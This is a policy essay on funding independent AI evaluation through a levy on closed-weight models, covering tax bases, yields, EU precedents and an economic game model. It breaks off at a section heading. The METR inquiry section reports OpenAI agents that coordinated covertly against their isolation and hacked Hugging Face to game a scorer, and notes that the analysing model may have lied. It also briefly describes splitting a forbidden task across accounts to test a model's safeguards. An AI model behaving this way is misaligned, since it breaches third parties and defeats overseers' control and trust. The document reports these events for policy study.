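# Would a levy on closed model weights usefully fund independent AI evaluation?

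## What the levy would be and who pays for AI evaluation now

A levy on closed model weights would be a compulsory charge on AI developers that don't publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Most companies with the strongest models keep their weights private. The law would reserve the proceeds for outside experts who test the closed models, to give them an income that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine or on donors, some of whom hold stakes in those companies.

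### Closed weights and outside testing

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed-weight model. A customer sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and keep a copy that the company cannot take back. A model counts as open-weight even if its developer publishes neither the training data nor the code.

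Independent evaluation is testing by people the developer neither employs nor controls. SecureBio, for example, is an outside group that checks whether models could help someone cause biological harm. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. To test whether a model will assist a cyberattack, a red-teamer might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and submit them from several accounts. Red-teaming is not always independent, because developers' own staff do it too.

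Outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from CDT, a US civil-liberties nonprofit. But more money would not solve every problem, because it remains very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor intends.

Then there is access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort it into four kinds:

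- **Black-box:** the evaluator can send queries and read the answers.
- **Gray-box:** the evaluator also sees part of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer.
- **White-box:** the evaluator can inspect the weights, the architecture and the internal activity.
- **Outside-the-box:** the evaluator gets training data, source code, logs and company documents.

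Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while the developer of a closed-weight model decides who gets that access. In January 2026 outside evaluators mostly worked through the API, the interface that paying customers use. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment and often had only days. Some providers changed a model partway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results, and companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the evaluation data.

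This is the best reason for singling out closed weights, but it is a limited one. Published weights do not come with logs, training records or minutes of safety meetings. In the same paper, the open-weight developers Meta, Mistral and xAI are among the companies whose engagement with outside assessment has been more variable than that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell closed models.

### Why no single buyer pays enough

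Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $1 million, and the published result is worth $20,000 to each of 500 hospitals, banks and public agencies that use the model. The test is worth $10 million in total, ten times its cost. But no single organization will spend $1 million to gain $20,000, and each does best to wait for another to pay. Economists call the published result a public good, because one reader can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop people who didn't pay from learning it.

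The developer is the one buyer with a large stake, and developers pay for a good deal of testing. But a developer gains from tests only as far as they protect its own sales and reputation, and much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so Brundage and colleagues regard them as natural funders of auditors. But an insurer has reason to pay only for knowledge of the risks it covers.

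The public-good argument does not by itself justify a levy, because it supports paying for evaluation out of general taxation just as well. Charging developers requires a further premise, such as that those who create a risk should pay to have it measured. Charging only developers of closed models requires the more specific premise that withholding weights makes outside testing scarcer and more expensive. A university lab can examine an open-weight model on its own hardware, but to test a closed one it needs an account, tolerable usage limits and perhaps a contract. A levy could compensate for that cost, but it would not by itself give evaluators more access.

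An earmarked levy differs from both a tax and a fee. A tax raises money for the general budget, so an AI company's profits tax may fund roads or pensions. A fee buys the payer a particular service, such as processing a license application. An earmarked levy is compulsory, falls on a defined industry or activity, and must by law be spent on one stated purpose. If developers paid a fee for each evaluation, a company that wanted less scrutiny could order fewer evaluations. Under a levy, it would owe the same amount however many times evaluators tested its models.

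### Who pays now

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and those within about a year of them. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. It does not seem to have outgrown that range by late 2026, when its staff page listed at least 23 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy people. Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behavior in models, had 15 to 20 staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was far bigger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart had much less.

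British taxpayers fund the UK institute. Most of the nonprofits rely on philanthropy. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR received about $17 million of the $38 million awarded jointly to it and the research institute RAND, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024). METR's supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

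That rule has a drawback, because METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at the companies it studies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Barnes, says it competes directly with those companies for talent. AI companies are rich, and the salaries they offer largely determine how much it costs to hire a good independent evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues describe company payments as the other main source of cash. Usually the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Evaluators who compete for these contracts have a reason to please the client, and the resulting bias may be unconscious. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen stood to lose a large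 client and was also checking arrangements it had helped design. AI evaluators face a further pressure, largely separate from fees, because developers can refuse them access to the next model.

Companies have also tried pooling their money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. It makes grants for independent research, including new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. This is the closest thing the industry has to a shared fund, but the companies gave voluntarily, and the initial sum was smaller than METR's share of the Audacious grant.

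The last source is free model credits, which let an evaluator use a developer's model without paying. Even the strictest evaluators take them, because the developer of a closed model is often the only seller of what they need. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If a levy fund gave evaluators cash to buy credits at the normal price, part of the levy would go back to the companies that paid it.

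### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The best-documented recent case shows what such credits can buy. In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

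OpenAI then let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unsolvable exercises, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

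METR took no payment but accepted credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or some $67,000 for each day on site. It used this much because the investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), which they could not read unaided. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

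Sol had also taken part in the incident. Stan (2026) pointed out this overlap in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the investigators worried about it themselves. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the inquiry's basic scope and terms. METR reports that the company removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during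 drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

A levy could easily replace the credits, since the UK institute's annual budget would cover them for more than a hundred inquiries of this size. The invitation, the choice of questions and the control over redaction all came from OpenAI and would be harder to replace. Open weights would not have helped much either, because the crucial evidence was the transcripts. METR could not even query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident. Without a legal right of access, even a well-financed evaluation fund would still have had to wait for OpenAI's invitation.

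### The complaint about donors

METR took no cash from the company under investigation, but for some critics this is not enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organizations that includes METR. It argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity backed by oil money paid the environmental inspectors. Under METR's own policy, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the conflicts would trust an assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks such an outsider plainly would.

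In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the forum's written standard for independence, AEF-1, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives also regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies. Critics have also attacked the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. One of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the inquiry had ended. AI companies and safety officials defend the evaluators more generally, arguing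 that the research community has always been small and that people from the frontier companies are well suited to judge what the models can do.

METR refuses the most suspect money, while Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, accepts some of it and publishes the amount. Unconditional donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce lets no funder control its output and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. As of November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations.

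These rules deal reasonably well with direct conflicts. They do less about the conflict that most concerns Bak-Coleman, in which a donor has no say over any report but still gets richer as the industry grows. Bak-Coleman's argument in the first post is about structure and public trust, and it does not identify, or claim to identify, a finding that a donor softened. That makes it weaker evidence of bias, but the conflict is still a real problem for evaluators, because their reports are of little use if the public does not believe them.

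Donors' money also rises and falls with the industry. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and Stan (2026) traced the next wave of such giving to AI companies' stock market listings in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, the grantmaker Chen (2026) suspects that major safety funders beyond the companies' own employees are heavily exposed to AI too, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value or revenue. A levy that took a share of revenue would also bring in less money in such a crash, though a fund could build up reserves in good years.

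### The proposals that come closest

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay: payment by insurers, by regulators out of a common pool, by business customers in high-stakes sectors, or through "industry-wide levies" that an industry body or an independent entity would administer. They add that in some cases even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. They decline to recommend any of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work. According to MINT Research, Brundage has since publicly brought up pooled industry funding when asked how auditing should be financed at scale.

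Other proposals include an assessment fund with a rate of 0.05% and a clearinghouse for evaluations. California has begun to decide who may do the evaluating. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and a companion law creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The state must certify the verifiers by January 2028.

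Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this levy, charged on closed weights with the proceeds reserved for independent evaluation. The nearest ideas would charge all frontier developers, whether or not they publish their weights. An industry-wide levy would only raise money, while a levy on closed weights would also reward developers for publishing weights that they cannot recall once other people have copied them.

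Any such scheme would have to work at five points. First, lawmakers would choose a base, the quantity to which the rate applies, such as revenue or computing power. Second, developers would respond by paying, passing the cost to customers, moving the taxed activity or releasing weights. Third, whatever money the levy still raised would go into a fund, which somebody would control. Fourth, the fund would choose and pay evaluators, who would still need the developer to give them access. Fifth, the evaluators would produce findings, and because some findings would earn them more than others, the payment rules would influence what they looked for.

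## What would be taxed and how much it could raise

Before anyone can charge for closed weights, the law has to define them. GPT-5.6 Sol is plainly closed and gpt-oss is plainly open, but there are several arrangements around and between them. A developer can:

- use a model only inside the company, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face incident
- let customers use it through a hosted service, sometimes with tools for adapting it to their own data
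- hand the weights to selected people, such as approved researchers or a government customer
- let anyone download the weights under a license that limits what they may do with them
- publish the weights, code and training data for any use.

### Where "closed" begins

If the law exempted every model whose weights some outsiders can download, a developer could avoid the levy by sending its weights to a few chosen professors under a confidentiality agreement. An exemption limited to models that people may use for any purpose would still tax a developer that publishes its weights but forbids commercial use, even though any university could examine its model on the university's own hardware.

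Because the case for the levy is based on outside testing, the legal definition of an open model should probably depend on whether outsiders can inspect it. A model would count as open if anyone could download the complete weights without individual approval, run them, study them and publish the results. Its license could prohibit commercial use but not the publication of test results.

The exemption would also have to apply to a particular version of a model. OpenAI both sells closed models and publishes open ones, so the law cannot classify whole companies as open or closed. It cannot go by product names either, because a developer could publish a small or outdated version under the same name and keep selling the strong one. If a developer publishes the weights a year after launch, it should owe the levy for that year. Even a version-by-version exemption would not perfectly match what outsiders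 can test, because a chatbot may combine published weights with private filters and search tools, and someone who downloads the weights learns little about those.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case, because a levy on closed services would miss them. A levy on every model that outsiders cannot download would include them, but it would also include the thousands of small models that ordinary businesses train to sort mail or predict sales. The law therefore needs a size threshold as well.

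Two American bills contain thresholds that a levy could use, but neither distinguishes open from closed models. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (US Senate, 2026) starts at 10²⁵ operations and applies to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI businesses.

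The US House bill lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A levy on closed weights would give developers a financial reason to release them. The two policies could coexist, but together they would charge developers for withholding weights and could require a new risk assessment if they released them.

### Five possible bases

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share out costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. The choice of tax base depends on which reason matters most. A charge meant to pay for oversight should be steady and easy to measure, while one meant to change behavior should target that behavior as directly as possible. A levy on closed weights is meant to do both. The company that pays it may also pass the cost on to its customers,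 suppliers or staff.

Revenue from closed models is the easiest of the five bases to measure. Companies already count their sales and governments already audit them, and Faivre and Cen consider this familiarity one of taxation's main practical advantages. A levy on sales to customers in a country is also fairly hard to escape by moving servers or patents abroad. Revenue is harder to measure when a company sells several things together. If a subscription switches between a closed model and an open one, somebody has to divide the revenue between them. Google can put a model inside its search engine and earn money from advertisements, so a levy on model sales would not cover most of that use, while OpenAI would owe money on nearly every subscription.

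A levy on revenue could tax the same use twice when a cloud company sells access to another developer's model and both record the sale. The law could avoid this by charging only the developer. A levy on revenue would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Developers of closed models compete with open-weight models that anyone can download free, so they cannot raise prices at will, and their owners would probably bear part of the levy. Even if OpenAI passed on the whole of a 0.05% levy, a $20 subscription would cost only one cent more.

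Capital spending, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, is a worse base for the levy. Listed companies publish the total, but not the share spent on closed models. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with taxing electricity. A utility can measure how much is used, but someone still has to decide whether the electricity used for a web search counts as AI use when the search indirectly generates training data.

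The larger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. The cloud companies own the chips and record them in their accounts, and they also use their data centers to run open-weight models and online shops. A levy on capital spending would therefore fall on the cloud companies, which would pass some of it on to all their customers, including users of open-weight models. Also taxing what the developers pay in rent would tax the same chips twice.

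The US House bill contains a better measure, "AI-related development expenditures", which covers spending on the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, however the company classifies it in its accounts. It would include spending on rented chips, researchers' salaries and internal models. But a levy on all this spending would charge developers for protecting their weights and testing their own models, so lawmakers should exclude those items.

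Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. At $500,000 per 10²⁶ operations, the developer of a model at the US House bill's threshold would owe $500,000. The fund would collect $50 million only if the developers of closed models together used 10²⁸ operations in a year. Developers and cloud companies can count operations from their records, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better methods get the same ability from fewer operations, and a developer can cheaply train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The US Senate bill would have officials adjust its threshold every year for gains in efficiency. The House bill lets them raise its threshold but not lower it.

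The House bill adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, which makes sense for deciding whether a model is large enough to regulate. A levy that counted this way, however, would charge a developer five times for the same original run if it built five closed models from it. Training can also move to another country, just as Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water might push companies to compute offshore. The developer's owners would bear most of the cost at first, because a charge on training is the same whether the model then has a thousand users or a billion.

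*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models. Providers would pay the government a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The revenue is meant to replace taxes that governments would lose if AI took over paid work, but a levy for evaluation could be collected the same way. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts from outside. If that failed, the fallback would be a standard rate based on average use, and the last resort would be to inspect the system from within.

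A token is an odd unit to tax because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. A fixed charge per million tokens would cost speakers of some languages more than others, and a developer could shrink its bill by cutting text into larger pieces. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, but it turns the token tax into a revenue levy on one kind of sale. That levy misses free use, and it isn't obvious how it would handle flat subscriptions. Irwin and colleagues also cite evidence that providers can overstate token counts to customers. A fixed charge per token would tempt providers to understate the count to the government, so the law should require them to report the same count to customers and the government.

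Their plan would exempt sales to other businesses, because economists generally advise governments to tax final consumption rather than production. That is reasonable for a tax meant to fund the state, but it would remove a large part of this levy's base, and a closed model that helps a bank assess loans needs testing as much as one that helps a student write essays. Irwin and colleagues, who favor token taxes, judge them easy to audit and low in risk to innovation. They judge a tax on computing operations easy to audit too, but high in risk. Their research agenda includes the problem of how to tax models that people run on their own hardware, which this levy would mostly avoid because it exempts open weights.

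A flat charge per model would match the cost of evaluation most closely, since each new model needs new tests however few people use it. Twenty closed models at $2.5 million each would yield $50 million. But developers release models in several sizes, update them often and adapt them for single customers, and each version could count as a separate model or as part of an existing one. A developer could avoid the charge by presenting a major change as a minor update, which would make work harder for both evaluators and tax officials. A flat charge also would not reflect how widely people use a model, and it would burden a start-up far more than Google.

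Revenue looks like the best thing to tax for raising money, but the law would have to tax each sale only once, attribute some income to models inside larger products, and set a minimum payment for big internal models. Taxing development spending would avoid the last two requirements, but technology companies would have to honestly separate their AI spending from their other spending.

### What the rates would bring in

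*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that frontier companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. It estimates that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each top company, which it notes is close to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The paper justifies the rate by this comparison with financial auditing, not by the cost of testing models. The fund would be set up by agreement among companies, including developers that publish their weights.

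Capital spending has since grown greatly. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives that year's plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

| Base | Size | Rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
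| Capital spending of one top company, 2025, low end | $19 billion | 0.05% | $9.5 million |
| Capital spending of one top company, 2025, high end | $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million |
| Meta's capital spending, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.05% | up to $72.5 million |
| Microsoft's capital spending, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.05% | $85 million |
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.05% | up to $102.5 million |
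| Amazon's capital spending, 2026 | about $220 billion | 0.05% | $110 million |
| All four companies, 2026 | up to $740 billion | 0.05% | up to $370 million |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | about $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | about $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million |

The $370 million is an upper limit, because it applies the rate to everything these companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. It counts OpenAI and Anthropic only through the data centers they rent. Koivula and Tlaie liked that their fund would grow automatically with the pace of AI development. The largest single contribution would have more than doubled in a year, from $50 million to $110 million. The need for evaluation probably did not grow at the same rate, since a company can double its spending on data centers without doubling the number of models that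 need tests.

Todd's $100 billion revenue figure is annualized, meaning it projects a recent rate of sales over a full year. Companies growing this fast will have taken in less over the past twelve months, so a levy on last year's accounts would raise less than the table suggests. But a levy on all closed-model revenue would also raise some money from Google and other developers.

Even a yield of $50 million would be a lot of money in this field, about three times METR's share of the Audacious Project grant. The credits for METR's inquiry at OpenAI would take less than 1% of it. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $50 million would pay for 100 evaluators and $100 million for 200, in a profession of a few hundred. The UK's AI Security Institute costs more than $50 million and probably a little less than $100 million.

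The number of evaluators would not grow as quickly as the funding, though. If the fund suddenly had $100 million to spend, part of it would probably go to higher pay for people already doing the work, which is a reason to start near 0.05% of revenue. The burden on developers matters little to the choice of rate, because even 0.1% is a tenth of a cent per dollar.

### What technology companies already pay for oversight

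The closest working precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under it, operators of platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervising them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as a very large search engine. OpenAI therefore already faces a charge for its own oversight, though the charge doesn't depend on whether it publishes its weights.

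Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the European Commission starts by estimating what supervision will cost next year, rather than by setting a rate. It divides that sum among the services on its list, adjusting for the number of users and how many days of the year each service was on the list. It then caps each company's bill at 0.05% of the group's worldwide net income (profit) in the previous financial year. Any amount above one company's cap is added to the bills of companies still below theirs.

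If supervision costs €60 million and companies A, B and C have equally large services, each would owe €20 million before the cap is applied. Company A made a loss, so it pays nothing. Company B made a profit of €10 billion, so its cap is €5 million. Company C made €120 billion and has to pay the remaining €55 million. Meta has complained that companies that record a loss pay nothing and the others make up the difference, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The cap would be a serious flaw in an AI levy because developers can have enormous sales and influence while still losing money, and they could then pay nothing.

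The fee raises roughly what supervision requires. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the actual cost at €42.56 million, which was lower partly because new staff arrived later than planned. The rules require the Commission to deduct any surplus from a later year's estimate. The money paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff and for outside help, including €3.54 million spent on nine contracts for technical support and expertise. The fee can evidently fund outside experts, though these contracts made up about 8% of the spending.

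An AI levy could copy the practice of setting the budget first and then the rate. With a budget of $100 million and $100 billion in closed-model revenue, the rate would be 0.1%. If revenue then fell by 80%, a fixed rate of 0.1% would bring in only $20 million. With a fixed budget, the rate would rise to 0.5% and the evaluators would still get $100 million. Developers would dislike a rate that rises in a crash, so the law would still need a cap, preferably set as a share of revenue.

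The fee has also led to years of litigation. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills for 2023, and on September 10, 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had counted users with a common method that relied on data from outside firms, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The court ruled that this method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block, rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies.

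It was a narrow victory for the companies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found no error in the duty to pay and accepted a common counting method in principle. It also kept the annulled decisions in force for up to twelve months after its judgments become final, so that the Commission could fix them. The Commission then appealed both judgments (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*).

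More cases followed. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists actions by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, which object to the user counts and to the use of profits from the whole corporate group. The sums are small for companies of this size. Meta expected a bill of about €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A low rate would evidently not keep an AI levy out of court, so the legislature should write the method for measuring the base into the law. Revenue would be easier to measure because companies already report it, so nobody would have to estimate it from outside data.

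New York has adopted a similar charge for AI developers. Its RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must split the office's costs through "pro rata assessments," according to Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This is the nearest American precedent for making AI developers pay for oversight, but the money funds a government office rather than independent evaluators, and large frontier developers owe the charge whether or not they keep their weights closed.

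The fee in the US House bill is much narrower. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and pay enough to cover the cost of the registration scheme. They would pay for the expensive work themselves by hiring an outside auditor every year, and those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier. A developer could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result. Auditors and verifiers would have a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems they need.

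The US Senate bill would take far more from the industry than a levy of 0.1% of revenue, and would give none of it to evaluators. Companies would issue new shares to the government until it held half of their equity. The income would fund payments to the public and services such as health care and housing.

A levy may also be easier to pass than most AI regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other bills often need 60 of the 100 votes. But Senate rules let members strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress could probably raise the money this way, but a right for evaluators to inspect closed models would most likely need a separate law.

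## How developers would respond to a tax on keeping weights closed

At a rate of 0.1%, a developer that earned $10 billion a year from a closed model would owe $10 million. It could avoid the levy by publishing the weights, but then any cloud company could sell access to the same model, and the developer would lose much of the $10 billion. Few companies would do that to save $10 million. The levy would have to be much higher before publishing made sense. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work out how much higher.

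### When publishing would pay

Their paper describes a game between two companies. The "generalist" has already built a general-purpose AI model. The "specialist" adapts it to a particular job, as a medical software firm might adapt a chatbot for hospitals. A regulator first announces how open a model has to be to escape a penalty. The companies then bargain over the revenue, the generalist decides how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The symbols are:

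- ω, the openness that the generalist chooses, from 0 (closed) to 1 (every component public, with no limits on use)
- θ, the openness threshold that the regulator sets
- p, the penalty that the generalist pays if ω is below θ
- α₀, the AI model's performance when the generalist finishes it
- α₁, its performance after the specialist has improved it, which also equals the sales revenue that the two companies share
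- δ, the generalist's share of that revenue if the model is closed
- ε, the value of the reputation that the generalist gains from a fully open model, per unit of performance
- c, the cost of running the model, per unit of performance, which passes from the generalist to the specialist as the model opens.

Releasing the model also costs the generalist α₀ω, for documentation and safety work. Its payoff is revenue plus reputation, minus the costs of release and running and any penalty:

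(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

The p drops out once ω reaches θ. If the generalist keeps its model closed, ω is close to 0 and the payoff is

δα₁ − cα₁ − p

If it opens the model just far enough to escape the penalty, ω equals θ and the payoff is

(εθ + δ(1 − θ))α₁ − α₀θ − c(1 − θ)α₁

At the break-even penalty these two payoffs are equal. The terms δα₁ and −cα₁ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

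p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

When the generalist opens its model, it loses revenue (δ) and pays for the release (α₀/α₁), but it gains reputation (ε) and saves on running costs (c). These terms are all multiplied by θ because the generalist opens the model only as far as the threshold.

If the specialist cannot improve a strong AI model, α₀ and α₁ are both 1. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the break-even penalty is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.695. The generalist earns 0.49 from a closed model before any penalty and loses 0.205 on one open enough to comply. It can also withdraw the model and earn nothing.

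| Penalty | Payoff if closed | Payoff if open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | −0.205 | Stay closed |
| 0.0005 (0.1% of the generalist's revenue) | 0.4895 | −0.205 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | −0.205 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.205 | Withdraw the model |
| 0.8 | −0.31 | −0.205 | Withdraw the model |

The generalist developer absorbs a small levy and leaves the market if the levy is very large. It never opens the model, because staying closed becomes unprofitable at a levy of 0.49, well below the level at which opening would be as profitable as staying closed.

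The prediction that the generalist would leave depends on a doubtful assumption about the cost of release. Opening its model halfway is assumed to cost 0.5, as much as it earns from selling the model closed. That is hard to believe, because the company already has the weights on its servers. If release were free, the open payoff would be 0.295 and the break-even penalty would fall to 0.195, and the generalist would publish rather than leave. That penalty would still be 39% of its revenue, or 390 times a levy of 0.1%.

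The calculation also holds the revenue split and final performance fixed, but both can change in the full game. A penalty moves the bargain in the generalist's favor, and the specialist puts more work into an open model. With the same α₀, ε and c, Qiu and colleagues find a range of rules under which a strong developer does open its model and stays in business, though it earns less than before and the specialist earns more.

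If the generalist stays closed, it bargains for a larger share to make up for the penalty, so the specialist bears part of the cost. A levy on OpenAI might therefore also cost the businesses that build on its models. Qiu and colleagues call this outcome a deadweight loss because the penalty in their game is a compliance cost that produces nothing useful, whereas the proceeds of a levy would pay for evaluations.

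When the AI model is weak, regulation can leave both companies better off. In one example, α₀ is 0.1, c is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model almost fully closed and each company earns about 0.048. If the regulator sets an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model to 0.6 and the specialist raises its performance from 0.102 to 0.275. The generalist's payoff rises to 0.0575 and the specialist's to 0.109. The generalist never pays the penalty, but the threat of it changes the bargain enough to make opening the model worthwhile.

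The break-even formula overestimates the penalty needed in this case. It gives 0.083 with the pre-regulation values and 0.195 with the post-regulation values, but a penalty of 0.05 is enough. The formula assumes that the AI model performs equally well open or closed, while here the specialist more than doubles the open model's performance. Even so, a penalty of 0.05 is more than the generalist's whole profit from the closed model.

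If the game is roughly accurate, the developers most likely to publish their weights in response to a levy are those whose models worry evaluators least. Some developers already publish such models without a levy. Qiu and colleagues cite Google, which releases less capable open models and keeps its best ones closed.

The game leaves out competition between developers. If a rival published a comparable model, a closed model would earn less and its owner would have less to lose by publishing it, so real developers might respond more to a levy than the game predicts. The game also represents openness as a single number and assumes that more of it is generally good, which leaves out the risks of releasing a dangerous model. Because the game starts after the generalist has built its model, it cannot predict whether a levy would discourage a company from building its next model.

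### Money for evaluators or open weights

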